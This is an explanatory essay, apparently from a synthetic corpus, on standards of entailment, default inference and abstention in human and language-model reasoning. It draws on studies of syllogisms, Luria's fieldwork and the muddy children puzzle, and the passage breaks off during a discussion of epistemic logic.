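# Why language models answer "not enough information" on underdetermined premises and how this affects their logical reasoning

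## What it means for premises to be enough

Large language models are computer programs that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. After this training, a model can continue a text but doesn't reliably respond to requests. Developers therefore train it further on example requests and replies until it behaves as an assistant, a stage called instruction tuning. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are trained this way. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2024) chose instruction-tuned models for the reasoning tests in *Rulebreakers Challenge* because such models are more likely to follow the instructions in a prompt.

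Assistants sometimes reply that there is not enough information to answer a question. That reply can be right, but in other cases most people would have answered at once by combining the same words with common knowledge. To judge a reply, we need a standard for when the premises (the starting statements) are enough to settle a question. Several standards exist, and they disagree about ordinary cases.

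A man eats at a restaurant. The waiter brings the bill, the man hands over his card, and a few minutes later he leaves. Did he pay?

### Three standards, one diner

Under strict entailment, nobody can tell whether the man paid. Premises entail a conclusion if it is true in every situation in which they are true, including far-fetched ones. Perhaps the card machine rejected the card and the man slipped out while the waiter fetched the manager, or perhaps the owner waived the bill. Both possibilities fit the story, as does the ordinary case in which he paid, so the premises entail neither "he paid" nor "he didn't". A question is underdetermined when the premises entail neither answer.

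(Strictness itself comes in two grades. "Tom is tall and thin" entails "Tom is tall" whatever "tall" and "thin" happen to mean, and Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, call this formal entailment. "Tom is thin" entails "Tom is not overweight" only once the meanings of the words are fixed, which they call semantic entailment. Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024), in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, keep to the narrower grade. If Ann sits to Bob's left, then Bob sits to Ann's right, but they would not call that step logically valid, because it leans on what "left" and "right" mean. The diner fails both grades. Handing over a card doesn't mean paying in any dictionary.)

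People who build software to read news articles or answer questions need a looser standard, and in the 2000s they settled on one called textual entailment. The *RTE-5 Main Task Guidelines*, which the US standards agency NIST wrote for a 2009 contest, define a text as entailing a statement if a human reader would infer that the statement is most likely true. For example, "John purchased the book" should entail "John paid for the book", even though it is theoretically possible to buy something without paying for it. The diner example is very similar, so by this standard the man paid. "Mary criticized the proposal", however, should not entail that she rejected it. Many inferences fall between these two examples, but according to *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020), the instructions steered annotators away from pairs where the inference had some chance of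 holding but not a clearly high one. The tests therefore contain fewer borderline cases than ordinary conversation does.

The remaining standard concerns the speaker. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, the philosopher held that people in conversation normally cooperate, each making the contribution that the purpose of the talk requires. His two maxims of quantity are to be as informative as the exchange requires and no more informative than that. Suppose a friend tells the story of the diner, knowing that the machine rejected his card, but leaves out that fact, the one thing worth telling. A listener who assumes cooperation takes the friend to convey that the man paid, although the friend never said so. Grice called what a speaker conveys in this way, beyond the words themselves, an implicature.

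A speaker can take back an implicature, but not an entailment, without contradiction. In *Local Textual Inference*, Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch (2005) give the example "I had the time to read your paper". Anyone would gather that the speaker read the paper, until the speaker adds "but I decided to go play tennis instead". With an entailment, such an addition makes the sentence false, as in "Bill murdered John, but John is alive".

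In the diner example, considering the typical reader or the cooperative speaker leads to the same conclusion, so the two are easy to confuse. Someone who watched security camera footage instead of hearing the friend's account would still conclude that the man paid, because people who hand over a card and walk out usually have. But nobody chose what to leave out of the footage, so the viewer can't infer anything from a speaker's silence. In other cases, the inference depends almost entirely on that silence. If Sue says that she has four children, listeners conclude that she has no more than four, and general knowledge about families has almost nothing to do with it.

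Which standard is the right one? Each runs into trouble if applied everywhere. Korman, Mack and colleagues, in *Defining Textual Entailment*, point out that strict entailment cannot get from "There are Algerians in Paris" to "There are Algerians in France", since Paris could have ended up in some other country. It also makes a self-contradictory text entail everything whatsoever. Going by logical form alone produces results that readers throw out on sight, and Chan and colleagues built a whole dataset of them. From "If Anne is in Sweden, then she is not in Stockholm" and "Anne is in Stockholm" it follows, by a perfectly respectable rule, that Anne is not in Sweden. (Add the fact that Stockholm is in Sweden and the premises contradict each other: Anne is in Stockholm, so she is in Sweden, so she is not in Stockholm.)

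Arkoudas and Batzoglou call the typical-reader standard "entailment by democracy" and object that typical people make systematic mistakes in reasoning. A model that learns to match their judgements could score well by copying those mistakes.

It seems best to judge whether premises are enough by the purpose of the question. A friend who asks whether the man paid wants the answer a reader would naturally infer, but an accountant who needs to know whether the money arrived should not accept that inference.

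### True, False and Unknown

Researchers often put the matter to models as a three-way logic test: the model receives some premises and a hypothesis, and labels the hypothesis True, False or Unknown. Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering*, define the labels as follows, with S for the premises, H for the hypothesis, ⊨ for "entails" and ¬ for "not":

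- True: S ⊨ H
- False: S ⊨ ¬H
- Unknown: S ⊭ H and S ⊭ ¬H

H is True if it holds in every situation that fits the premises, False if it holds in none of them, and Unknown if it holds in some but not others. Unknown is as definite a claim as True and needs as much support. To prove it, it is enough to describe two situations that fit the premises, one where H holds and one where it fails. In the diner example, these are a situation where the card went through and one where it didn't.

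The labels also constrain one another. If H is True then ¬H is False, and the other way round, while Unknown stays Unknown. Suppose a model labels "the man paid" Unknown and "the man did not pay" False. At least one label is wrong, and one can know this without reading the premises. (All this assumes that the premises are consistent. Contradictory premises entail both H and ¬H, and then the scheme breaks down.)

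The two traditions use the word "unknown" differently. NIST asked contestants to answer ENTAILMENT, CONTRADICTION or UNKNOWN according to the judgment of a typical reader. The claim that John paid for his book is ENTAILMENT by that standard but Unknown on a strict logic test. A count of "unknown" answers is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which standard the answer key uses.

A further choice concerns what to make of silence. Under the open-world assumption, whatever the premises neither state nor allow one to prove counts as unknown. Under the closed-world assumption it counts as false. Take these premises from a restaurant's till:

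- Table 2 has paid.
- Table 5 has paid.
- Any table that has paid gets a receipt.

| Hypothesis | Open world | Closed world |
|---|---|---|
| Table 2 gets a receipt | True | True |
| Table 7 has paid | Unknown | False |
| Table 7 gets a receipt | Unknown | False |

The closed-world reading is natural for a till record or a train timetable, because people assume that such lists are complete. With facts and rules as simple as these, this reading never produces the label Unknown, because a hypothesis either follows or is false. A new premise can also overturn a closed-world conclusion. For example, adding "Table 7 has paid" to the list changes the label from False to True. In the open world, a new premise that is consistent with the old ones can change an Unknown to True or False, but it can never overturn a True or a False.

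Under the closed-world assumption, "he paid" is False, because the story neither states it nor contains a rule from which it follows. The same statement is therefore True to a typical reader, Unknown under strict logic in an open world, and False in a closed one. False is an unreasonable answer here, because people who tell stories don't list everything that happened. But Arkoudas and Batzoglou count the closed-world assumption among the commonsense principles that tests of inference in ordinary language bring in, so it is worth checking whether a given test uses it.

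### What speakers leave out

An unstated premise is a fact that a text omits because speaker and hearer both take it for granted. Such premises are common even in mathematics. For example, a school problem gives the sides of a rectangular field and asks for the area. As Arkoudas and Batzoglou note, the text doesn't formally entail the answer, because it omits what a rectangle is and how to compute an area. Still, nobody would accept "not enough information" from a pupil for that reason. The answer follows strictly once the missing definitions are added, just as the conclusion about the Algerians does once "Paris is in France" is added.

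The diner is a harder case. The conclusion that he paid would follow strictly only with the added premise "anyone who hands over a card in a restaurant and then leaves has paid", which is false. People actually believe that such a person has normally paid, and a premise with "normally" supports a conclusion only by default, until something contradicts it.

In *Hey, guess what*, Chi, Choi and colleagues (2026) had to separate likely events from entailed ones when they collected pairs of events for a study of what people find typical. They kept "Mary gives Linda advice" followed by "Linda listens", where the second event is very likely but might not happen. They excluded "Mary arrives at Linda's party" followed by "Linda has a party", because the first sentence entails the second.

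Programs have drawn default inferences for half a century. *What Makes SAM Run?* (Lehnert, 1975) described a program called SAM that answered questions about restaurant stories. In one story, John goes to a restaurant, orders lobster, leaves a large tip and goes. The story doesn't mention the bill, but when asked "Who paid the bill?", SAM answered "John."

SAM did this with a script, a stored outline of what happens in a familiar kind of situation. Some acts in the restaurant script are constant: the customer sits down, orders, eats and pays. Other details vary, and the script supplies defaults for them. For example, the waiter brings the bill unless the story specifies something else. A sentence such as "John went to a restaurant and didn't pay the check" overrides the script.

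Adding to a text can therefore cancel a default conclusion. Korman and colleagues give an example from the children's book *The Giving Tree*, where "And the tree was happy" supports the conclusion that the tree was happy until the next sentence, "But not really."

Korman and colleagues leave probability out of their definition and ask whether a typical reader would be justified in inferring the statement itself. NIST's wording ("most likely true") instead encourages treating a default as a bet on whatever is most probable. Korman and colleagues have a good counterexample to that view, in which John entered a million-ticket raffle. He almost certainly lost, but a reader isn't entitled to conclude outright that he did, because somebody wins and there is no good reason to think it isn't John. If they are right, no probability cut-off will separate good abstentions from bad ones. "The text doesn't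 settle it" is the right answer to the raffle question but not to the diner question, even though John's losing is surely more probable than the diner's having paid.

Writers who state everything to avoid this problem may imply things they don't mean. Kravtchenko and Demberg (2022), in *Informationally redundant utterances elicit pragmatic inferences*, consider the remark "John went grocery shopping. He paid the cashier!" Everyone assumes that shoppers pay, so a listener looks for a reason why the speaker mentioned it, and may conclude that John usually doesn't. In their experiments the effect was far weaker without an exclamation mark or a similar signal, and Chi and colleagues found it consistently only after "And hey, guess what". So writers often leave a fact out because they think it is too obvious to mention.

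What is obvious depends on the audience. New Zealanders can infer "Phil Rudd is from New Zealand" from "Phil Rudd is from Tauranga" without help, but most other people can't. Korman and colleagues conclude that textual entailment holds relative to a group of readers. (This kind of background knowledge is weaker than what logicians call common knowledge, where everyone also knows that everyone knows, and so on without end. The difference matters when several people reason about each other.) It is also impossible to test the understanding of language alone, without any background knowledge. Zaenen and colleagues wanted the tests to come as close to that as possible, but they conceded that nearly everything people write relies on shared calendars and measurements, and that it would be pointless to exclude facts such as Baghdad's being in Iraq.

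### The text and the reasoner

"Not enough information" can mean that the premises do not determine the answer, which is true or false regardless of who is reading. It can also mean that the reader has not worked out the answer, which may be true of one reader and false of another.

Fermat's Last Theorem shows that premises can entail a conclusion without anyone knowing that they do. The usual axioms of mathematics always entailed the theorem, but nobody knew whether it was true until Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. In 1990, a mathematician would have been right to say "I don't know whether it follows" but wrong to say "the axioms don't settle it". Korman and colleagues describe the difference in terms of justification, saying that a justification for a conclusion can exist without any particular reader having it.

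Premises can also be insufficient when the hypothesis is true. One text in NIST's guidelines reports that a recovery team brought up an old space capsule on the thirtieth anniversary of the first moon landing. The hypothesis is that humans first reached the moon in 1969. Most readers know this is correct, but the official label is UNKNOWN because the text has to contribute something to the conclusion, and here readers would be relying entirely on their own knowledge. A reader who answers "unknown" is describing only the text and may still know that the hypothesis is true.

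A model's answer of "Unknown" can mean two things. Huang and colleagues distinguish genuine underspecification, where the premises entail neither a statement nor its negation, from what they call "epistemic" Unknown, where the premises do entail one of them but the model still answers Unknown because of uncertainty, instability or a conservative habit. A reader with an answer key can tell the two apart. Without one, it is probably best to ask the model to support its answer. One step of Huang and colleagues' method does this by requiring the model to name the missing premise if it keeps the label Unknown.

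People and models can also go from "I looked for a proof and found none" to "there is no proof". That step is fine when the search covered everything, as it easily can with three premises. With thirty premises and a conclusion eight steps away, a failed search is only weak evidence that no proof exists, so the honest wording is "I found none".

### Abstaining, hedging and refusing

Abstentions, hedges and refusals are easy to confuse. An abstention gives no answer. A hedge gives a qualified answer. A refusal turns down a request because the model judges it harmful or improper, and does not show whether the evidence would have been sufficient.

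Lehnert's restaurant story has examples of the first two. John learns that everyone gets a free drink of their choice, and he orders the cheapest one. Answering "I have no idea" when asked why he did so is an abstention. When asked whether John enjoyed the lobster, SAM answers "Probably", which is a hedge. A refusal would be a chat assistant declining to help someone who asks how to walk out of a restaurant without paying.

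"Yes, almost certainly, unless there was a problem with the card" is arguably the best reply about the diner, because it answers the question and names the assumption on which the answer rests. A three-way test doesn't allow a hedged answer, so a model that would have hedged has to pick between True and Unknown. This can make it look more or less confident than it would in conversation.

Leaving refusals aside, and counting a hedge as an answer, there are four possible outcomes:

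| | The model answers | The model abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **Settled question** | Correct, if the answer is the right one | Error: unwarranted "unknown" |
| **Unsettled question** | Error: unwarranted answer | Correct abstention |

(A model can also answer a settled question wrongly, with True in place of False. That is a plain mistake and has nothing to do with abstaining.)

A model can avoid either error by always committing the other, so a low rate of one is meaningful only alongside the rate of the other. On a test with 60 settled questions and 40 unsettled ones, a model that always outputs "unknown" never gives an unwarranted answer and gets 40 questions right without any reasoning, but its coverage, the share of questions on which it commits to an answer, is zero. A model that never abstains has full coverage and no unwarranted "unknown", but it gets all 40 unsettled questions wrong.

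The row a case belongs in also depends on the standard. The diner belongs in the bottom row under strict entailment, so an unqualified "yes, he paid" is an error. If a friend just wants to know how the evening ended, the diner belongs in the top row, and "not enough information" is the wrong answer.

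## What people conclude from the same premises

Psychologists have been giving people short sets of premises since the early 20th century, and people often decline to conclude anything, even when the premises settle the question. Critics who call a model's "not enough information" unwarranted often assume that a person would have drawn the conclusion. That is surely true for the diner, but not for every set of premises.

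### Jack, Anne and George

Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The options are "yes", "no" and "cannot be determined".

The problem comes from the work of Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto. In Scientific American's *Rational and Irrational Thought* (2009), the psychologist Keith Stanovich reports that more than 80% of people choose "cannot be determined". The correct answer is yes, and it takes two cases to prove it:

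- Suppose Anne is married. Then Anne, who is married, is looking at George, who isn't.
- Suppose Anne isn't married. Then Jack, who is married, is looking at Anne, who isn't.

Anne must be either married or unmarried, and the answer is yes either way. The premises don't settle whether she is married or which married person is looking at an unmarried one, but the question is only whether there is such a person. People apparently notice that they lack a fact about Anne and stop there, without checking whether it affects the answer.

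(A pedant could still defend "cannot be determined". Nothing in the puzzle says that Anne is a person. If Anne is a parrot, then Jack is looking at a parrot, a parrot is looking at George, and no married person is looking at an unmarried one. So "yes" depends on an unstated premise. It seems unlikely that four people in five had parrots in mind.)

Stanovich calls the method of working through every possibility "fully disjunctive reasoning". He argues that most people can do it when they know the problem requires it, for example because "cannot be determined" isn't among the options, but that they otherwise give the answer that takes the least effort. Intelligence helps surprisingly little. Stanovich puts the correlation between IQ and avoiding this sort of shortcut at 0.20 to 0.30, where 1 is a perfect correlation. With Maggie Toplak and Richard West, he found that people with high IQs were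 only slightly more likely to work through the possibilities unprompted.

Removing the option to say that there is not enough information tells people that an answer exists, but it also leaves only "yes" and "no", so someone who guesses at random will be right half the time. Better reasoning therefore doesn't account for all of the improvement in scores without the option. Differences in *Decision Trees and Disjunctive Problems* are also hard to attribute to reasoning alone, because 91% and 74% of participants chose "no solution possible" on two puzzles borrowed from Toplak and Stanovich, but the puzzle without that option was a different one.

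Wording also affects people's answers. For Syntagm's *HCI/UX-Related Logical Problem* (2016), William Hudson replaced the three people with three stacked blocks, each coloured red or blue. The top block is red, the bottom one is blue, and the middle one's colour is hidden. Respondents had to say whether a red block was directly on top of a blue one. The same proof as before shows that the answer is yes. Among 463 people who didn't recognise the puzzle, 44.1% answered yes, 45.8% said they needed to know the middle block's colour, and 10.2% answered no.

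That is still a lot of unwarranted abstention, though far less than Stanovich reports for Anne. Hudson suspects that people think less abstractly about a person than about a block. It may also help that Hudson's puzzle spells out the two possible colours, while Levesque's leaves readers to work out for themselves that Anne is either married or not. (The volunteers chose to take part, so some of the gap may come from who they were.)

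A model that answers "cannot be determined" about Anne makes the same mistake as most people. The answer is wrong, however common it is, because a proof by cases settles the question.

### Bears nobody had seen

In the early 1930s the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria led expeditions to villages and nomad camps in Uzbekistan and Kirghizia, where collective farms and literacy courses were just starting. Luria recalls in *The Making of Mind* that, to avoid anything like an exam, the researchers talked at length with people in tea houses or around evening campfires and worked their problems into the conversation as if they were riddles, while an assistant took notes.

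Some of the problems were syllogisms, arguments that draw a conclusion from two premises. One of them stated that all bears in the snowy far north are white and that Novaya Zemlya, a group of Arctic islands, lies in that region. The listener then had to say what colour Novaya Zemlya's bears are.

The premises entail that the bears are white. A 37-year-old villager replied that there are different sorts of bears. Asked again, he said he had seen a black bear and never any other kind. When the interviewer pressed him on what the words implied, he answered that only someone who had been there could say. He kept to this even after a young Uzbek who was listening volunteered that, going by the words, the bears must be white.

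Counihan (2008), in *Looking for logic in all the wrong places*, reproduces Luria's counts. Of 15 illiterate peasants, 9 immediately solved syllogisms close to their own experience, such as one about where cotton grows, and the other 6 solved them when asked to go by the interviewer's words. When the content was unfamiliar, as with the bears, 2 solved the syllogisms immediately, 4 more did so after the same request, and 9 never did. Fifteen young farm activists who had taken short courses solved both kinds immediately.

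Luria argued that the villagers distrusted premises from outside their own experience and didn't take "all bears" as a universal statement, so they treated the syllogism as separate sentences. There is some direct evidence for the last point. Before asking for conclusions, the researchers had people repeat the problems. One person who had heard that precious metals do not rust and that gold is a precious metal repeated this as just two questions, whether precious metals rust and whether gold does.

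Later readers have doubted that this shows an inability to reason. The villager's refusal can be written as an argument: if I could tell, I would have seen; I haven't seen; so I can't tell. *Does The Hedgehog Climb Trees?* (1998), a conference paper on these debates, reports that Moore pointed out in 1986 that this form is valid. Sylvia Scribner heard a very similar argument in later interviews with Kpelle villagers in Liberia. She told a man that all Kpelle men are rice farmers and that Mr Smith is not a rice farmer, but he declined to say whether Mr Smith was Kpelle. He explained that he could answer if he knew Mr Smith in person, but he didn't, so he couldn't.

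(As logic, his argument is slightly worse than Moore's. "If I know him, I can answer" leaves open that there's another way to answer. What he evidently meant was "only if I know him", and then the argument is fine.)

Scribner sorted people's justifications by whether they appealed to the premises or to what the speaker already knew or believed. Kpelle villagers appealed to the premises in 22.3% of their justifications and to their own knowledge or beliefs in 68.1%. Appeals to the premises made up 75.0% of justifications among Kpelle students and 82.3% among American students. These categories are a poor measure of abstention, because Scribner first put "don't know" in a leftover category with irrelevant answers and later grouped it with appeals to personal knowledge. Counihan also objects that many answers belong in both main categories. For example, Khamrak, a miller Luria interviewed, first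 said that he had never seen the bears, and later that "to judge from the place, they should be white".

Counihan, who ran similar interviews in South Africa, argues that "I don't know" is a normal way of engaging with such premises. In her interviews, less schooled people found certain "if" premises easier than certain "all" premises. She attributes this to everyday speech, where "all" usually sums up how things happen to be and seldom states a rule. If so, "all bears there are white" sounds like a traveller's report, and it is sensible to wonder whether the traveller is reliable.

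Another account, which *Does The Hedgehog Climb Trees?* finds highly plausible, is that the syllogism is a genre, like the riddle or the folktale, whose rules people learn at school. These odd rules require people to accept the premises without checking them and to add no other information. Scribner and Michael Cole found that among the Vai of Liberia, who have their own script, literacy without Western-type schooling did not lead people to reason this way.

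*Reasoning From Unfamiliar Premises*, a study in *Psychological Science*, provides the best evidence that Luria's villagers could have drawn the conclusion. Researchers gave problems with unknown or counterfactual premises to illiterate, unschooled adults and to adults with a little schooling. With a minimal prompt, both groups relied on experience, as the villagers had. When told to think of the premises as being about a distant planet, both groups reasoned accurately and justified their conclusions from the premises. That instruction couldn't have taught them logic, so they must already have been able to reason this way once they understood what kind of question they were being asked.

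(The intelligence researcher James Flynn, in a passage that Language Log's *One question, two answers, three interpretations* quotes, took Luria's interviews to show that reasoning about purely hypothetical situations is a modern habit, one that people today manage without difficulty. "Habit" fits the planet experiment well. "Without difficulty" seems generous, given what people do with Anne.)

The villager who answered "I don't know" failed the task, because the interviewer was asking only what his words implied, and they implied that the bears were white. But the villager was answering a question about the actual bears, and a valid argument gives no information about the bears to someone who doesn't trust its premise. He wouldn't speak about what he hadn't seen, which is a stricter standard for asserting things than the interviewer's.

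### When another premise undoes the conclusion

Under strict entailment, adding a premise never cancels a conclusion. People don't behave that way. Take these premises:

- If John has finished his meal, he asks for the bill.
- John has finished his meal.

It follows that John asks for the bill. If we add the premise "If the waiter is in the room, John asks for the bill," many readers will hesitate, because nobody has said where the waiter is. But the original two premises still entail the conclusion.

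Ruth Byrne published experiments on this effect in 1989 and described people as "suppressing" valid inferences. It's easy to see what goes on if one writes out the two readings, with P for "John has finished", R for "the waiter is in the room", Q for "John asks for the bill" and → for "if … then":

- As separate rules: P → Q, R → Q, and P. These entail Q.
- As one rule with two conditions: (P and R) → Q, and P. These don't entail Q, because R is missing.

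"Not enough information" is an error on the separate-rules reading but correct on the combined reading, where a reader could even name the missing premise. Readers can't tell which reading is meant from the grammar alone. "If he is late for a train, John asks for the bill" has exactly the same form, but it sounds like another reason for asking, so nobody would withdraw a conclusion because of it. Readers tell the cases apart because they know that getting a bill requires a waiter but not a train.

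Byrne similarly wrote, in a passage Counihan quotes, that explaining how people reason requires explaining how premises of the same apparent form "can be interpreted in quite different ways". Psychologists have nonetheless continued to treat such cases as reasoning failures. In 1999, for example, Byrne and two colleagues partly blamed the Chernobyl disaster on the operators' failure to infer that the test must stop, given that it could continue only if the turbine was turning fast enough and the turbine wasn't. Counihan replies that if the operators had other requirements in mind, as Byrne and her colleagues themselves suggest, then they misjudged whether the turbine's speed was reason enough to stop, rather than making a logical error.

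An answer key based on the grammatical form of the sentences marks "not enough information" wrong, although the reader who gave that answer may have reasoned correctly from an ordinary interpretation of them.

### Who says that nothing follows

In all these cases, people abstain where the answer key has a definite answer. They also make the opposite error, giving a definite answer where they should abstain, and the most careful comparison with models covers both errors.

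*A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Eisape, Tessler and colleagues, 2023) uses all 64 syllogisms of a classical type. Each has two premises, and each premise relates two groups through "all", "some", "none" or "some are not". There are 64 because each premise can take four forms and the groups can be ordered in four ways. In 27 of them, a conclusion follows about the two groups that never appear together in a premise. For the other 37, the right answer is "nothing follows".

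Suppose that some artists are bakers and some bakers are chemists. These premises don't determine whether any artists are chemists, because the bakers who are artists and the bakers who are chemists may be different people. Even so, it's tempting to conclude that some artists are chemists.

The human data came from an earlier online experiment in which 139 people answered all 64 problems, choosing each time from eight possible conclusions and "nothing follows". Eisape and colleagues gave four sizes of Google's PaLM 2 the same 64 forms, each with 30 sets of unrelated nouns, for 1,920 problems in all, and told the models to think step by step.

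On the 27 problems with a valid conclusion, people were right about half the time and the best model about 75% of the time. On the 37 without one, the models almost never answered "nothing follows", so their accuracy was close to 0%. People were also reluctant to give that answer, but much less so. A model that gets 75% of the 27 problems right and none of the other 37 scores about 20 out of 64, or 32%, while answering "nothing follows" every time would score 37, or 58%.

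The models also made some of the same errors as people. Given that no artists are bakers and all bakers are chemists, most people conclude that no artists are chemists. That's wrong, because an artist can be a chemist without being a baker. The correct conclusion, assuming there are some bakers, is that some chemists (the bakers) are not artists. Only 3% of human answers were correct, and PaLM 2 did very badly at every size.

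Eisape and colleagues tested 2023 models that had learned to predict text but, unlike assistants, had received no further training to match human preferences. The scoring may have made the models look worse, because it discarded any output that didn't contain one of the listed conclusions word for word, and a model might well write "no conclusion can be drawn" instead. They note that the problem was especially severe with their step-by-step prompt and that a different way of questioning the models could elicit that answer. Still, these models erred by concluding too much, so they lacked whatever makes later assistants answer "not enough information" too often.

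### Rules that readers refuse to apply

The instruction-tuned models that Chan and colleagues tested in 2024 also concluded too much, but for a different reason. The researchers use the term "rulebreakers" for arguments like the earlier one, which puts Anne in Stockholm but not in Sweden. Another is "Anne is in Stockholm or somewhere in Sweden; Anne is not in Sweden; therefore Anne is in Stockholm." The rule ("P or Q; not Q; therefore P") is valid, but the conclusion is absurd because Stockholm is in Sweden.

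Chan and colleagues generated 12,800 rulebreakers and paired each with a control argument by changing one word. For example, if Germany replaces France in an argument about Paris, the same rule gives a conclusion that anybody would accept. They asked six models whether each conclusion followed, using ten phrasings of the question. A model scored on a pair only if it answered "no" to the rulebreaker and "yes" to the control. Random guessing would score 0.25 on average, and always answering "yes" would score 0.

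Only one model, the smaller of two Llama 3 versions, scored above 0.6, and two of the six did no better than random guessing. All six did well on the harmless twins but lost points by answering "yes" to the rulebreakers. The models could recall the relevant geography but didn't use it. Chan and colleagues had first asked them to complete sentences such as "Stockholm is in" and had dropped the 20 cities that any model got wrong.

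When the models wrongly answered "yes" to a rulebreaker, they tended to give that answer a lower probability than when they rightly answered "yes" to a twin. The conflict therefore had some effect on the models, but too little to change their answer.

This test allowed only yes or no (or true or false), so a "no" doesn't mean "unknown". But both answers depend on whether world knowledge is allowed to override the form of an argument. With the diner, the complaint is that models use too little background knowledge and so fail to conclude that he paid. They also used too little of it in this test, but here they reached a confident conclusion. Neglecting common knowledge can therefore lead a model either to miss a reasonable conclusion or to draw a wrong one, depending on what the wording alone supports.

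### Plausibility, and how far people agree

More recently, *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (Karakaş, 2026) tested whether language models use such knowledge. In the sentence "The bodyguard of the model who ran away from reporters was very strong," the grammar allows either person to be the one who ran away, but fashion models flee reporters more often than bodyguards do. Karakaş wrote 40 Turkish sentences with this kind of ambiguity. Plausibility favoured the person in the bodyguard's position in half of them and the person in the fashion model's position in the other half.

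Eighty-six native speakers read the sentences and quickly chose an answer. They picked the person in the bodyguard's position 65.2% of the time when plausibility favoured that reading and 26.3% when it didn't.

Karakaş didn't put the question to the language models directly. For each sentence he took two short continuations, one for each reading, and compared how probable the model found them, averaging over the words or word fragments (tokens) in each:

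s = (1/k) × Σ log P(token | everything before it)

Here k is the number of tokens in the continuation, and the model's preferred reading is the one whose continuation has the higher s. A small Turkish model didn't shift. A compact reasoning model shifted 10 points in the right direction, and Qwen3-30B, the strongest of the three, shifted 20 points in the wrong direction.

Little can be concluded from the individual numbers. Qwen3 was tested on only 20 sentences, so its reversal, 7 choices out of 10 against 9 out of 10, could easily be chance, although a finer comparison of the probabilities did find a reversal that chance was less likely to explain. Karakaş left out the strongest models for Turkish, and all three tested are far weaker than the leading assistants of late 2026. The models also only scored continuations, whereas people answered a question. The safest conclusion is that these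 three models showed nothing like the human shift when they weren't asked to think about plausibility. The results don't establish whether a leading assistant would show that shift when asked "Who ran away?" or whether it would decline to answer.

Even when plausibility favoured one reading, people chose the other roughly 26% to 35% of the time. They chose a reading more often the more strongly a separate set of ratings favoured it, but on many sentences there was no single human answer for a language model to match.

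Disagreement about a syllogism is different, because some of the people are wrong and a proof can establish which ones. Eisape and colleagues note that people's wrong answers to a syllogism usually vary, with a few exceptions where nearly everyone makes the same mistake. But no proof can establish who ran away from the reporters, and a reader who picks the bodyguard has broken no rule of logic or grammar.

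The textual-entailment standard relies on what a typical reader would infer, so it works well when nearly all readers agree, as they presumably do about the diner. When readers split 65–35, it's much less clear what the typical reader infers. An answer key that records only the majority's choice treats that split as a plain "yes" and counts "can't tell" as wrong, just as if every reader had agreed. It would be fairer to keep the proportions and accept hedged answers such as "Probably the fashion model, though it could be the bodyguard," which many people would give if the experimenter let them.

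## Puzzles about who knows what

Nobody can prove which person ran away from the reporters, but in puzzles about knowledge, a proof can show whether any answer is correct, including "I don't know". The characters often give that answer, and the others learn something from hearing it. A short calculation shows when it stops being correct.

### Three children, two muddy foreheads

Ada, Ben and Cleo have been playing outside. Ada and Ben have mud on their foreheads and Cleo doesn't. Each child can see the other two foreheads but not their own. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy, and asks anyone who knows that they are muddy to raise a hand. Nobody does. He asks again, and this time Ada and Ben raise their hands together. How did they work it out?

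One can solve this by listing every arrangement of mud and striking out the ones that don't fit what happens. Logicians call each arrangement a possible world. Three letters describe each world, with M for muddy and C for clean, in the order Ada, Ben, Cleo. The real world is MMC.

| What happens | Worlds struck out | Worlds left |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has spoken yet | none | 8 |
| The father says that at least one child is muddy | CCC | 7 |
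| First question: no hand goes up | MCC, CMC, CCM | 4 |
| Second question: Ada and Ben raise their hands | MMM, MCM, CMM | 1 |

In MCC, Ada would see two clean foreheads and raise her hand at the first question, because somebody has to be muddy. Ben would do the same in CMC, and Cleo in CCM. Nobody raises a hand, which rules out all three worlds.

At the second question, Ada sees that Ben is muddy and Cleo is clean. This fits only MMC and CMC, and CMC has already been ruled out, so she knows that she is muddy. Ben works out that he is muddy in the same way. Cleo sees two muddy foreheads, which fits both MMC and MMM, so she keeps her hand down. But in MMM nobody could have raised a hand yet, so once Ada and Ben raise theirs, Cleo knows that she is clean.

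A child knows something if it is true in every remaining world that fits what the child sees. This is entailment again, with the child's own observations among the premises. Ada sees the same two foreheads at both questions, but "I don't know" is right the first time and wrong the second, because she has since seen that nobody moved after the first question.

The children need the father's remark to work out whether their own foreheads are muddy, even though every child can already see a muddy forehead. Without it, each child in each of the eight worlds could imagine their own forehead the other way round, so nobody's silence would rule anything out, and "I don't know" would stay correct however often the father asked.

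The remark makes it common knowledge that somebody is muddy. Before the remark, Ada knows that somebody is muddy, but she can't be sure that Ben knows, because if she is clean, Ben sees two clean foreheads. After the remark, everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on.

### What the puzzle takes for granted

The solution uses several premises that the story doesn't state:

- The father tells the truth, and every child hears him.
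- Every child draws every conclusion that follows, and does so before the next question.
- A child who knows that they are muddy raises a hand, and nobody else does.
- Every child sees whose hands are up.
- All of this is common knowledge.

Suppose Ada suspects that Ben wasn't listening. His failure to raise a hand then tells her nothing about her forehead, CMC stays on the list, and "I don't know" is the right answer at the second question too. It makes no difference whether Ben was in fact listening. (Anyone who has tried asking real children the same question twice will see that these are generous assumptions.)

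Common knowledge has infinitely many layers, but the puzzle needs only a few of them. With two muddy children, Ada has to know that Ben knows there is mud. With three, Ada has to know that Ben knows that Cleo knows there is mud, and each further muddy child adds a layer. The assumption of common knowledge is enough for any number of muddy children.

Strictly speaking, "not enough information" is a defensible answer to the story as people usually tell it, but it is a silly one because these unstated premises are conventions of the genre. A reader new to logic puzzles might not know them, just as Luria's villagers hadn't learned the conventions of syllogisms, and might reasonably wonder whether the children are good at logic.

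### When one drawing can replace a description

Artemov (2022), in *Towards Syntactic Epistemic Logic*, objects to an easily missed step in the usual solution. The solver draws the eight worlds as a Kripke model, with lines joining the worlds that a given child can't tell apart, and then treats the model as if it were the puzzle. The children have to reason with the model too, since Ada works out what Ben would do in the world CMC, so the solver also assumes that the model is common knowledge. Artemov remarks that a solution that merely assumes this belongs to a different puzzle, about robots programmed to reason with that model.

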